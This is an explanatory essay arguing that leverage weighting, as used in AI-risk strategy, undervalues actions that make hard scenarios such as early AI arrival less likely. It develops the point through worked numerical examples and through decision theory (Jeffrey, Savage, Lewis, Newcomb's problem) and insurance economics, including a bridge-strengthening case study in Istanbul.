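# Why leverage weighting undervalues actions that make hard AI scenarios less likely

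## What leverage weighting counts and what it leaves out

Leverage weighting is a way of choosing what to work on when the future could go in several very different directions. Someone using it lists the possible futures, gives each a probability, estimates how much good a given effort would do in each, and multiplies the two numbers. Some people who try to reduce the risks of advanced AI use the method, under various names or without naming it, because they face an unusually wide range of possibilities. AI systems able to do all of AI research might arrive next year or in 2045, and progress after that might race ahead within months or take many years. The most useful thing to do today depends on which of these happens.

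A scenario is one of a set of mutually exclusive ways the future may go, each with its own probability. In a hard scenario, a good outcome is less likely. The usual example is the early arrival of powerful AI, which leaves little time to make the systems safe. Another is a fast takeoff, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. People in the field worry most about AI takeover, an irreversible loss of human control to AI systems.

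Leverage is how much a given effort improves the expected outcome if a particular scenario occurs. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, uses the word in this sense and treats the scenario's probability separately. This separation is useful because a listener can't tell from "I work as if AI will arrive in 2027" whether the speaker thinks 2027 is likely, or thinks it is unlikely but expects their work to count most in that case.

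### Why effort goes to the undecided cases

Effort does little where the outcome is already settled, which is why political parties send volunteers to close districts. Suppose the chance of a good AI outcome rises along an S-shaped curve as safety work accumulates. The curve is flat at the bottom, where the problem is hopeless, steep in the middle, and flat again at the top, where things were going to be fine anyway. On the standard version, the logistic curve, the slope at any point is proportional to the chance of success times the chance of failure. That product is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at odds of 99 to 1 in either direction. A month of work therefore does about 25 times as much good in the balanced scenario as in a nearly safe or nearly lost one, so it is better spent on the balanced scenario even if that scenario is much less likely.

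Where this points depends on how worried one is to begin with. For someone who puts the overall risk well below half, the balanced scenarios are the unexpectedly bad ones. For a deep pessimist they are the unexpectedly good ones. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists versions of both arguments: the optimist should look to unusually early arrival, because most of the remaining danger sits there, and the pessimist to later arrival, where survival is still possible. (Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some stated level of capability.)

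Crowding gives a separate reason. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, wrote the value of a little extra work on a problem as

v = p × m

where p is the probability of facing the problem and m is the chance that the extra work solves it. When nobody knows how difficult a problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, he reasoned, the chance of success should rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra unit is then worth less in proportion to how much work the problem will receive altogether. If AI arrives late, many more people will have had their turn at the safety problem. Say they do ten times as much work in that case. Then today's extra unit does a tenth as much good there, and early arrival merits equal attention even if it is only a tenth as likely.

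People have since applied the method to personal decisions. *Timelines to what?*, an essay in the newsletter Multiplier, uses it to assess whether someone should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The essay starts with an estimate of when the important decisions about AI will fall, multiplies each period's share by the leverage a person would have in it, and rescales the results to total 100%. This raises the share for the years before 2029 from 15% to about 44%, and the degree no longer looks worthwhile.

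The method works for a question like that one. One person's master's degree has no visible effect on when AI arrives, so Multiplier can treat the probabilities as given. The same is true of a choice between two technical research projects that wouldn't affect the pace of AI development. The method runs into difficulty when one of the options would itself change how likely a scenario is, such as a campaign to slow development or an agreement between rival governments.

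Cotton-Barratt's report shows how easily this slips by. His simplest model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. He calls that assumption questionable and builds another model without it, in which today's work attracts more. But p goes into both models in the same way, as a number the worker takes from outside. Neither one has a place for the value of making early arrival less likely. (He was asking a different question, how to divide safety work between early and late arrival, so this is hardly a mistake on his part. It becomes one if somebody borrows the formula to judge a campaign.)

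### The missing term

Take just two scenarios. The hard one has probability p and value V_H, and the easier one has probability 1 − p and value V_E. Value runs from 0 to 1, and it does no harm to read it as the chance that things turn out well. The expected value of the future is

EV = p·V_H + (1 − p)·V_E

An action can change V_H, V_E or p. Write ΔV_H, ΔV_E and Δp for the changes, put the new figures into the formula, multiply out and subtract the old expected value. For a small action the result is

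ΔEV = p·ΔV_H + (1 − p)·ΔV_E − Δp·(V_E − V_H)

(Multiplying out also leaves a product of two small changes, Δp·(ΔV_H − ΔV_E). It hardly matters when one action is small, though it does come up when two actions have to share the credit.)

Leverage weighting adds up only p·ΔV_H and (1 − p)·ΔV_E, the gains within each scenario weighted by that scenario's probability. It omits the last term, which is the probability shift, Δp, times the value gap, V_E − V_H. That term has a minus sign because Δp is negative when p falls, so making the hard scenario less likely counts as a gain whenever the easier scenario is better.

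An invented example shows how large the omission is. The hard scenario has a probability of 0.40 and a value of 0.30, and the easier scenario has a value of 0.80. The expected value is therefore 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.60. A research project would raise the value of the hard scenario by 0.05, while a campaign would cut its probability by 0.04. Neither would have any other effect.

| Action | p | V_H | V_E | Expected value | Actual gain | Score under leverage weighting |
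|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.600 | – | – |
| Research | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.620 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Campaign | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.620 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.638 | 0.038 | 0.020 |

The two projects are equally good, but leverage weighting gives the campaign a score of zero because it counts only improvements within each scenario. The campaign leaves the value of the outcome at 0.30 in the hard scenario and 0.80 in the easier one. Its benefit comes from shifting four percentage points of probability from the hard scenario to the easier one. Similarly, judging a fire service only by the damage per burning house would give it no credit for wiring inspections that prevent fires.

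The error can also make an action look better than it is. Suppose the research also speeds up AI development enough to raise the hard scenario's probability from 0.40 to 0.44. The expected value is then 0.602, so nearly all the benefit is gone, but the score under leverage weighting is still 0.020.

Economists use the same arithmetic to explain changes in an average. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) splits the change in average exposure to generative AI into the effects of reallocation between kinds of job, redesign of jobs of a given kind, and the interaction between the two. Reallocation corresponds to the probability shift and redesign to the within-scenario gain. Reporting only the redesign effect would leave out a real part of the change in the average.

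Machine learning has a closer parallel, because there the decision-maker's own choice changes the mix. When a bank uses a model to approve loans, applicants learn what gets a loan approved and adjust, so the bank soon faces different applicants from the ones in its data. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) proves that the slope of the expected loss is then the sum of two parts. The first is the ordinary slope, with the population held still, and the second comes from the way the population moves in response to the model. With two scenarios in place of a population, the second part is the probability shift times the value gap.

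Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, studied repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data, each time assuming that the data will stop changing. They show that this can be provably suboptimal even when the model shifts the data in a simple way. They call the assumption of a fixed distribution "at best naive and at worst catastrophically misleading". A strategist who revises the probabilities every year and then weights by leverage again is doing something similar, because the calculation still leaves out the strategist's own influence on those probabilities.

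Cyffers and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the shortcut ends up close to the best model when a model's effect on the population is small enough. How much the omission matters in a given case therefore depends on how large the omitted effect is.

### What a point of probability is worth

To compare the two kinds of project directly, set their gains equal. Research that helps only in the hard scenario gains p·ΔV_H. A campaign gains the value gap times the fall in p. Dividing one by the other gives the exchange rate, the within-scenario gain (in points) that is worth as much as a one-point fall in the hard scenario's probability:

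exchange rate = (V_E − V_H) / p

In the example, this ratio is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25. Cutting the hard scenario's probability by one point is worth as much as a 1.25-point improvement within that scenario, which is why the 4-point campaign and the 5-point research project had equal value.

Because p is in the denominator, the rarer the hard scenario is, the more a point of its probability is worth relative to a point of improvement within it. With p at 0.10 and the values unchanged, the rate is 5. The research now helps in only one future out of ten, whereas moving a future from the hard scenario to the other is worth the full value gap however rare the hard scenario was. Prevention still isn't the better choice against every unlikely danger, because a small probability is presumably much harder to reduce by the same number of points. Taking four points off a probability of 40% removes a tenth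 of it, while taking four points off 10% removes two-fifths.

The comparison is less awkward in proportions. Removing a tenth of the hard scenario's probability gains a tenth of p·(V_E − V_H), and so does closing a tenth of the value gap from inside the hard scenario. These gains are equal whatever the value of p. In the example, one project removes exactly a tenth of the probability and the other closes exactly a tenth of the gap. In practice, it may be easier to ask which takes fewer resources, making the hard scenario a tenth less likely or bringing its value a tenth of the way up to that of the easier one.

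Most real research would also help somewhat in the easier scenario, and the exchange rate leaves that benefit out. If the research also raised V_E by 0.02, it would add 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012, for a total gain of 0.032. The campaign would then have to cut the hard scenario's probability by 6.4 percentage points to match that. Leverage weighting correctly counts this benefit, and a corrected version should too.

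### Dividing the credit when both projects go ahead

The research and the campaign each gain 0.020 when done separately, but together they gain 0.038, which is 0.002 less than the sum. The difference is the product of two small changes, which the formula for one small action could leave out. Each project makes the other less valuable. The campaign makes the hard scenario less likely, so an improvement within it is less likely to matter, and the research makes that scenario less bad, so avoiding it is worth less.

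The campaign's share of the 0.038 is 0.020 if it is counted first, which leaves 0.018 for the research, and 0.018 if it is counted second. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) describes the same problem in the standard method economists use to split a change between two causes. The method assigns the joint effect to one cause or the other, depending on which the analyst assumes moved first. The order makes no difference if the joint effect is zero, but the two orders can give quite different answers if it is sizeable. Here the joint effect is 0.002, a tenth of what either project gains when counted first.

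Lloyd Shapley found a way to divide a joint gain that doesn't depend on the order in which contributors are counted, which he explains in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967). A contributor's share, now known as the Shapley value, is the average amount it adds to those who came before it when all possible orders are equally likely. This is the only division that satisfies a few mild conditions, among them that the shares add up to the whole and that contributors in identical positions get equal shares. With two projects there are two orders, so each project gets the average of 0.020 and 0.018, which is 0.019, and the two shares add up to 0.038.

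That is a fair way to settle who did what afterwards, for a prize or a track record. People disagree about whether it should also guide the choice of what to do next. Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that it should. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A project costing $2,000 would produce 15 units of good, and two separate projects costing $1,000 apiece would produce 10 each. If both give to the large project, neither has a reason to leave, because leaving would lose the 15 units and gain only 10. Yet they would have produced 20 by funding the two smaller projects. Shapley values favor the smaller projects, because each person is credited with 10 units for funding one of them and only 7.5 for sharing the large one.

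The example shows that two people can each reason about their own effect and still end up in the worse arrangement. But they can avoid this by comparing the totals for the two arrangements, 15 and 20, without dividing any credit. The Shapley rule also gives the wrong answer if Bob has already committed his $1,000 to the large project. If Alice follows the Shapley figures, she prefers 10 to 7.5 and gives to a small project. The large project then fails for lack of money, and the world gets 10 units instead of 15. Alice needs to know how much her choice changes the total, given what Bob is going to do.

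The same holds for research and campaign, because only the marginal gain matters for choosing the next action. If the campaign is certain to go ahead, the research adds 0.018, so a funder should choose an unrelated project that adds 0.0185 for the same money, even though the research's fair share of the credit would be 0.019. If the campaign is certain not to happen, the research adds 0.020. A funder should use 0.019 only if they think the campaign is exactly as likely as not, because the expected gain is then the average of 0.018 and 0.020.

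### When the omission is large

The missing term is the value gap multiplied by the action's effect on p, so it is large only if both factors are large.

The campaign's gain depends on the gap in value between the two scenarios. If the easier scenario in the example were worth 0.35 and the hard one still 0.30, the same campaign would gain 0.002, a tenth of what it gained before. If the easier scenario were worth less than the hard one, the campaign would do harm. This is possible because a scenario can be easier in one respect, such as keeping AI under control, and worse in others.

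A Forethought note gives a reason to take the possibility seriously. It treats the value of the future as the chance of avoiding AI takeover multiplied by how good the future would be without takeover. Taylor's rough estimates of how good it would be are 0.21 if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's are much lower (0.044, 0.068 and 0.043) but are also highest for 2035. Both expect the risk of takeover to fall as the date moves back. Delay from 2027 to 2035 therefore improves both factors. Delay from 2035 to 2045 lowers the risk of takeover but makes the future without takeover worse, mainly because Taylor and MacAskill think authoritarian governments are more likely to be in the lead by then. On Taylor's figures, this second delay is a gain only if it nearly doubles the chance of avoiding takeover (by a factor of 1.93), which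 is impossible if that chance is already above about 52% in 2035. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is about 63%.

These numbers are uncertain. The paper acknowledges that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have changed which date came out best. The point about signs still holds. For someone who believes the later scenario is worse overall, restoring the missing term counts against slowing down.

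V_H and V_E are averages, and the futures that an action moves from one scenario to the other may be far from average. If "early" means before the end of 2027, a campaign that delays AI from November 2027 to February 2028 turns an early arrival into a late one by definition but changes little else. Multiplying such a shift by the full gap of 0.50 would greatly overstate the gain. The shift should instead be multiplied by the difference between what those particular futures would have been worth without the action and what they are worth with it.

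The other factor is whether the action can change p at all. Suppose the money for the research instead funded a campaign that lowered the hard scenario's probability by 0.1 percentage points. The gain would be 0.0005, one-fortieth of the research's, so a score of zero would be close enough. The same is surely true of many actions by individuals, but surely not of a treaty between the two leading AI powers, if they can reach one.

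The effect on p is also much harder to estimate than a within-scenario gain, which may be a large part of why people leave it out. Cyffers and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for their classifiers. The data show how the population behaves under models already in use, and predicting its response to a new one takes some counterfactual extrapolation. AI strategists are worse off than the bank, which can at least try several models in turn. But leaving the effect out treats it as exactly zero, which is a strong claim to make by default about an action whose whole purpose is to change the odds. Strategists can safely leave it out only if they sort the futures by features that none of the available actions can affect. Whatever the campaign achieves then shows up inside the scenarios, where leverage weighting counts it.

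## The disarmament puzzle: scenarios that depend on the choice

Decision theorists examined this condition during the Cold War, using an argument for giving up nuclear weapons. Either there will be a war or there won't. If there is one, a country is better off having disarmed, because less of it will be destroyed. If there is peace, it is also better off, because it has saved money. So it should disarm, no matter how likely war is.

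The philosopher Richard Jeffrey discussed the argument in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), in a section titled "Dominance, and a Fallacy". One option dominates another if it does better in every scenario. *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), a blog post on the book, quotes the premise that Jeffrey found missing from the argument: "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed". If that premise holds, the dominant option is the better one. Anyone who believes in deterrence will reject it. If nuclear weapons deter attackers, disarming makes war more likely, so it can be the worse choice even though it does better both in war and in peace.

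Some invented figures show how this can happen.

| Choice | Value if war | Value if peace | Chance of war | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarm | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Stay armed | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

Staying armed has the lower value in both scenarios but is better overall, because it makes the much worse scenario less likely. With these values, the two choices break even if staying armed lowers the chance of war to 0.20, so deterrence has to cut the risk by at least half to justify the weapons. Jeffrey also considered a reply that an advocate of disarmament could make, which is that weapons deter attack but make accidental war more likely. If accidents add back 15 of the 30 percentage points that deterrence removes, the armed country's chance of war is 0.25 and its expected value is 0.625, so disarming is better. The dispute is then about the net effect of the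 weapons on the chance of war, which the original argument treated as irrelevant.

The mistake is easier to see in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study.

### The same mistake with probabilities attached

Unlike the disarmament argument, leverage weighting uses probabilities, but it uses the same ones for every option. If one option does better in every scenario, it will come out ahead whatever the probabilities are, so leverage weighting then repeats the disarmament argument's mistake.

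Take the disarmed country as the starting point and score a decision to arm. Arming lowers the value of the outcome by 0.20 if there is war and by 0.10 if there is peace, so its score is 0.40 × (−0.20) + 0.60 × (−0.10) = −0.14. The true effect is a gain of 0.07. (The omitted probability shift is worth 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The remaining 0.03 is the product of the changes, which is no longer negligible because the changes are large.)

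The research project and the campaign from the earlier example fit the same pattern. The research does better in the hard scenario and just as well in the easier one, yet the two projects are equally good overall. If the campaign had cut the hard scenario's probability by five points instead of four, it would have been the better project, with a gain of 0.025 compared with 0.020 for the research, but it would still have done worse in a scenario-by-scenario comparison.

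### Savage's states and Jeffrey's probabilities

The best-known theory of choice under uncertainty comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains how it works. Savage starts with states of the world, which are features of the world that the decision-maker has no control over. An act assigns an outcome to each state. "Go for a stroll without an umbrella", for example, assigns a miserable wet stroll to rain and a very comfortable one to dry weather. The value of an act f is

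U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is the probability of a state, and u(f(s)) is how good the act's outcome would be in it. P(s) doesn't mention the act. That is fine for strolls, because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain.

One of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, is that people comparing two acts should ignore any state in which both lead to the same outcome. If two strolls would be equally pleasant in dry weather, the choice between them should depend only on what they would be like in the rain. According to the encyclopedia, this is reasonable only if the acts don't affect how likely the states are. The research and the campaign both leave the value of the easier scenario at 0.80, so the principle implies that this number can't matter to the choice between them. Yet the research gains 0.020 whatever the easier scenario is worth, while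 the campaign would gain 0.024 if that scenario were worth 0.90 and only 0.016 if it were worth 0.70. Someone who weights by leverage has no reason to look at the value of the easier scenario, since neither project changes it, but which project is better depends on it.

Savage would say that "hard" and "easy" are the wrong states for this decision. The encyclopedia discusses the same problem for someone who enjoys smoking and is wondering whether to quit. Quitting changes how long she is likely to live, so lifespans don't fit Savage's theory as states, even though they are the natural possibilities to list. She needs states based on how her body is disposed to react to smoking. Quitting can't change that disposition, which determines how much she would benefit from quitting.

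Jeffrey's solution was to leave the list alone and change the probabilities. In his theory the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(s | A) × V(s and A)

where P(s | A) is the probability of the state given that the act takes place. For the campaign, the hard scenario gets 0.36 and the easier one 0.64, so the value is 0.36 × 0.30 + 0.64 × 0.80 = 0.62, the correct figure. Planners can keep whatever scenarios they find natural, as long as they estimate the probabilities afresh for each option. The theory has a technical drawback, which is that a person's preferences no longer determine a single set of probabilities. The encyclopedia suggests that this may be one of the main reasons why economists have largely ignored it.

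### Choosing scenarios that the action cannot change

A defender of leverage weighting can take Savage's side. If the trouble comes from scenarios whose probabilities depend on the action, the defender can use act-independent scenarios, whose probabilities are the same whichever available action one takes. David Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981) gives a general way to construct them. It divides the possibilities into "dependency hypotheses", each of which is a complete account of how the things a person cares about do and do not depend causally on what the person does now. The campaign may change whether the hard scenario comes about, but it doesn't change whether the world was one in which a campaign would work.

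For the campaign, this means replacing two scenarios with three.

| Scenario | Probability | Value without campaign | Value with campaign | Campaign's leverage | Probability × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard whatever we do | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard unless we campaign | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| Easy whatever we do | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Leverage weighting now gives the correct value for the campaign, 0.020, and for the research. Without a campaign, the research adds 0.05 in each of the two scenarios that turn out hard, for a total of 0.36 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.020. If both projects go ahead, the second term, 0.002, is lost because the campaign has made the middle scenario easy.

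The agreement is no accident. Lewis's formula for the value of an act A is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

where K stands for each dependency hypothesis in turn. Subtract the value of doing nothing, and what remains is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of the probability of each times the difference the act makes if that hypothesis is true. That is leverage weighting. Brian Skyrms, who developed his own version of Lewis's approach, makes a similar point about Savage in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*: the theory gives the right answers if one chooses states outside the causal influence of the acts. So there is nothing wrong with multiplying probability by leverage. The fault lies in doing it with scenarios that the action itself makes more or less likely.

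"Hard unless we campaign" assumes that there is a definite fact about what would happen in each case. As Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis doubted that there always is. Gallow imagines someone selling, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false. A formula built on such statements gives each a probability of zero, so it values the bet at zero even though the buyer is certain to lose at least $99. Lewis avoided the problem by letting each hypothesis specify the chances that would follow from each act.

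The campaign can be treated the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments are receptive. If they are, a campaign would lower the chance of the hard scenario from 0.40 to 0.20. Otherwise, the chance would stay at 0.40. In the receptive scenario the campaign's leverage is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, and multiplying by the 20% chance gives 0.020 again. This version may be more practical because people can look for evidence about whether governments are receptive. It is much harder to say what would count as evidence that this future is one of the 4% that a campaign would save.

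### What the redefinition asks of forecasters

The defence is mathematically correct, but people thinking about AI often don't use the method it describes. Forethought, Multiplier and Delaney all define their scenarios by date, and a campaign to slow development aims to change that date. Scenarios defined by takeoff speed have the same problem when the action being considered is a rule about how fast companies may proceed.

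A list of dependences is also hard to write down. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* shows that with *a* possible acts and *c* possible outcomes, such a list may need up to *cᵃ* states. For a smoker with two acts (continuing and quitting) and two outcomes, that makes four. The paper notes that these states have no familiar names and numbers them instead. With five possible policies and three possible arrival dates, the number rises to 3⁵ = 243. Nobody is going to estimate 243 probabilities, and the list would grow whenever someone proposed another policy.

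By the same formula, the table for the campaign should have four rows. The missing row, "hard only if we campaign", covers futures in which the campaign backfires, for instance because a rival government hears of it and speeds up. Suppose this row has a probability of 0.02, and "hard unless we campaign" has 0.06 instead of 0.04. The campaign's gain is still (0.06 − 0.02) × 0.50 = 0.020. A forecaster who already has a good estimate of the net effect can leave out the fourth row, but one who builds the estimate row by row and forgets that row will get 0.030, which is 50% too high.

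The more likely mistake is to leave out the middle row. Its probability is only 4%, and a planner with limited time might well drop every scenario below 5% or fold this one into "hard". Dropping it removes all of the campaign's credit. But leverage weighting is meant to find unlikely scenarios where an action has high leverage, and the campaign's leverage here is 0.50, ten times that of the research in any scenario.

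Fortunately, planners can get most of the benefit without a long list, by changing the question they ask about each scenario. "Suppose AI arrives in 2027. What would help?" rules out delay from the start, because in every future under discussion AI has arrived in 2027. "Suppose AI will arrive in 2027 unless somebody intervenes. What would help?" leaves delay open as an answer. In the invented example, the hard scenario is where things are heading in 40% of futures, and the campaign diverts a tenth of those to the easier scenario. Its leverage given that heading is therefore 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, the same as the research's, and 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020. There are still just two scenarios with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. But each now describes the course of events without the campaign, and the campaign can't change what would have happened without it. (If it might also backfire, it has negative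 leverage in some of the futures that were heading for the easier scenario.)

The planner still has to estimate what the campaign would do. The probability of "hard unless we campaign" minus that of "hard only if we campaign" equals the amount by which campaigning lowers the hard scenario's probability. A planner who has no idea how far a campaign would shift the odds therefore won't know what to put in the middle row either. The encyclopedia makes a related criticism of Savage, who wanted to infer people's beliefs from their preferences. Drawing up his table requires knowing which states the person believes to be independent of the acts, which is already one of the beliefs he wanted to infer.

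### When the choice is only a sign

Jeffrey's formula has its own complication. The probability of a scenario given an act can differ from its probability without the act either because the act affects the scenario or because the act is merely a sign of it. For example, someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads should think heads slightly more likely on the next toss, though the first toss has no effect on the second.

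Suppose a group campaigns if it hears alarming news from inside the AI companies, and otherwise stays quiet. After alarming news, the hard scenario has a probability of 0.50 without a campaign and 0.46 with one. After reassuring news, the probability is 0.40. An outsider who doesn't know what the group has heard will find the hard scenario more likely given a campaign (0.46) than given no campaign (0.40). With those figures, Jeffrey's formula makes the campaign appear to lose 0.030, but it actually gains 0.020.

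Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by everything that learning of it would indicate, as Jeffrey's formula does. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about. The two usually agree, but they differ in Newcomb's problem. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* sets a version of the problem on a game show with two doors. The contestant may open the first door alone or both. The producers have already put $1,000,000 behind the first door if they predicted that the contestant would open only that one, and nothing otherwise. The second door always has $10,000 behind it. The producers' predictions are 51% reliable, so on Jeffrey's formula opening one door has an expected payoff of $510,000 and opening both has $500,000. But the money is already in place, so opening both always brings in $10,000 more than opening only the first.

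Lewis thought that taking less money for the sake of a good sign was "an irrational policy of managing the news". His formula prevents this by using P(K), the current probability of each dependency hypothesis K, which stays the same whatever each act would reveal. Many philosophers disagree with him about Newcomb's problem and point out that people who open only one door tend to leave with more money.

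The disagreement hardly matters for the group with inside information, because the group knows what it has heard. If the news is alarming, a campaign lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.46, and Jeffrey's and Lewis's formulas both give a gain of 0.020. Some defenders of evidential decision theory say that the two formulas always agree, because people know their own leanings before they decide and so learn nothing more from the final choice. Gallow replies that the formulas agree only sometimes, because people may not know their own beliefs and desires well, may not know how these will determine their choice, or may choose without thinking about it.

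The difference matters more when two rivals think alike. The encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory describes a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. They have no contact, but each knows the other reasons the same way. One twin's cooperation is therefore good evidence that the other will cooperate, but it can't cause the other to cooperate. A causal theorist advises against cooperating, while an evidential theorist advises in favor of it.

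Suppose two governments with similar advisers each decide in secret whether to slow their AI programs. Each thinks the other has a 70% chance of slowing down if it slows down itself, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. An evidential theorist would credit slowing down with the full 40-point increase, while a causal theorist would credit it with none. If the governments could observe and respond to each other, some or all of the increase would be an effect of the decision, and the causal theorist would count that part too. Jeffrey's missing premise can therefore be read as a claim about causes or about evidence. In the disarmament example, it fails on both readings because weapons deter attack. When the two governments decide in secret, it fails only as a claim about evidence, so a causal theorist regards the dominance argument as sound.

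Gallow proposes a position between the two. He agrees with Lewis that an act should get no credit for being a sign that the world was already in good shape, but he thinks it should get credit for being a sign that the act will do a lot of good. For example, a group might be more likely to campaign when its contacts in government encourage it, so its decision to campaign would be some evidence that governments are receptive. If that evidence raises the probability of receptive governments from 20% to 30%, the campaign is still worth 0.020 on Lewis's formula but 0.030 on Gallow's view. The two figures are the same once the group has fully taken into account what its contacts have told it, because its decision then gives no further evidence about how the campaign will go.

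## Strengthening roads before an earthquake: preventing a loss or limiting it

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972) introduced the terms insurance economists use for the two kinds of benefit that leverage weighting treats differently. Self-protection is spending that makes a loss less likely, as a burglar alarm does, so it produces a probability shift. Self-insurance is spending that makes the loss smaller if it happens, as a sprinkler system does, so it produces a within-scenario gain.

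A town depends on two bridges. In an earthquake, each bridge survives with probability 0.7, independently of the other. Losing one would be a nuisance, but losing both would cost the town $100 million. The chance of losing both is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the expected loss is $9 million. The town could strengthen one bridge so that it survives with probability 0.9. The chance of losing both would then be 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the expected loss would fall by $6 million to $3 million. Alternatively, the town could buy a ferry, which would halve the loss if both bridges fell and so reduce the expected loss by $4.5 million.

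Under leverage weighting, with the chance of losing both bridges held at 0.09, strengthening scores zero and the ferry gets its full $4.5 million. (Doing both saves $7.5 million, not $10.5 million, for the same reason that the research and the campaign gained less together.)

### The best mix, and the effect of caution

Let r be spending on prevention and c spending on limiting the loss. The chance of the loss is p(r), which falls as r rises, and its size is L(c), which falls as c rises. Someone who cares only about the average outcome wants the lowest total of p(r)·L(c) + r + c. If both kinds of spending are worth doing at all, the best mix satisfies

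−p′(r)·L(c) = 1 and −p(r)·L′(c) = 1

where p′(r) and L′(c) are the changes produced by one more dollar. The last dollar spent on each must reduce the expected loss by exactly a dollar. The left side of the first condition is the probability shift times the size of the loss, which plays the part of the value gap.

Ehrlich and Becker were interested in people who dislike risk. With both kinds of spending included, such a person maximizes

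EU = (1 − p)·U(W − r − c) + p·U(W − r − c − L)

where W is the person's wealth and U(w) is how much they value having an amount w. Dislike of risk means that U flattens out as wealth rises, so a dollar matters more to someone who has just lost a lot of money.

Suppose the town has $110 million, and the ferry and strengthening the roads each cost $5 million. The last column of the table gives the certain amount that a very cautious town, which values wealth w at −1/w², would consider as good as facing the risk. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

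| Choice | Wealth if a bridge survives | Wealth if both fall | Chance that both fall | Expected wealth | Equivalent certain amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 110 | 10 | 0.09 | 101.0 | 32.0 |
| Strengthen | 105 | 5 | 0.03 | 102.0 | 27.9 |
| Ferry | 105 | 55 | 0.09 | 100.5 | 94.4 |

A town that decides by average outcomes strengthens the bridge and turns down the ferry. The very cautious town buys the ferry, and would rather do nothing than strengthen the bridge, even though strengthening it removes two-thirds of the risk.

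Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt proved in *Self-insurance, self-protection and increased risk aversion* (1985) that more risk-averse people always spend more on self-insurance but may spend either more or less on self-protection. Strengthening the bridges makes the worst case worse, because the town pays for the work even if it fails. If both bridges fall anyway, the town is left with $5 million instead of $10 million, whereas the ferry raises the worst case to $55 million. If strengthening removed the risk completely, the cautious town would gladly pay for it. Worry about a disaster is therefore not enough reason to favor prevention. A campaign to make a hard scenario less likely has the same drawback, because if it fails, the money is gone and the scenario is no easier.

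Insurance reverses both of the cautious town's decisions. Suppose an insurer will cover the whole loss for a premium equal to the expected loss, which is $9 million if the town does nothing. Buying the ferry would lower the premium to $4.5 million, which saves less than the ferry costs, so the town no longer buys it. Strengthening the bridge would cost $5 million but lower the premium to $3 million, which saves $6 million, so the town now strengthens it.

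Ehrlich and Becker's best-known finding is that market insurance is a substitute for self-insurance but can encourage self-protection. It is a substitute for self-insurance because both provide money or relief when the loss happens. It can encourage self-protection as long as the insurer notices the lower risk and reduces the premium. If the premium stays at $9 million whatever the town does, a fully insured town has no financial reason to strengthen anything.

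### Choosing which of Istanbul's roads to strengthen

Real road networks have many more than two bridges. In *Pre-disaster Investment Decisions for Strengthening a Highway Network*, Peeta, Salman and colleagues (2010) modeled Istanbul's highways as 25 junctions joined by 30 links. They picked five pairs of districts, each matching one where many people would probably be injured with one that had a lot of medical capacity. They wanted the shortest surviving routes between these pairs to be as short as possible on average. If no acceptable route survives, the model replaces the route's length with a penalty that represents something like the cost of a helicopter.

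Each link has a survival probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and strengthening raises it to 1. Strengthening every link would cost 11,640 units, and the researchers tested budgets of about 10%, 20% and 30% of that. They tested each budget with a low penalty, slightly longer than the longest acceptable route, and with a high penalty of 120, which puts more weight on keeping places connected at all.

Strengthening the weakest link first does not give the best plan here. Link 14 is the weakest, with a survival probability of 0.5, but strengthening it would cost 1,180 units, more than the smallest budget (1,164). Links 21, 22 and 25 are much better value. Together they form the shortest route between one of the five pairs, and the route's survival probability is only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.39. Strengthening all three costs 460 units and makes the route certain to survive. *Predisaster Preparation of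 Transportation Networks* (Schichl and Sellmann, 2015) reports that the best plans for all three budgets include these three links and leave out link 14.

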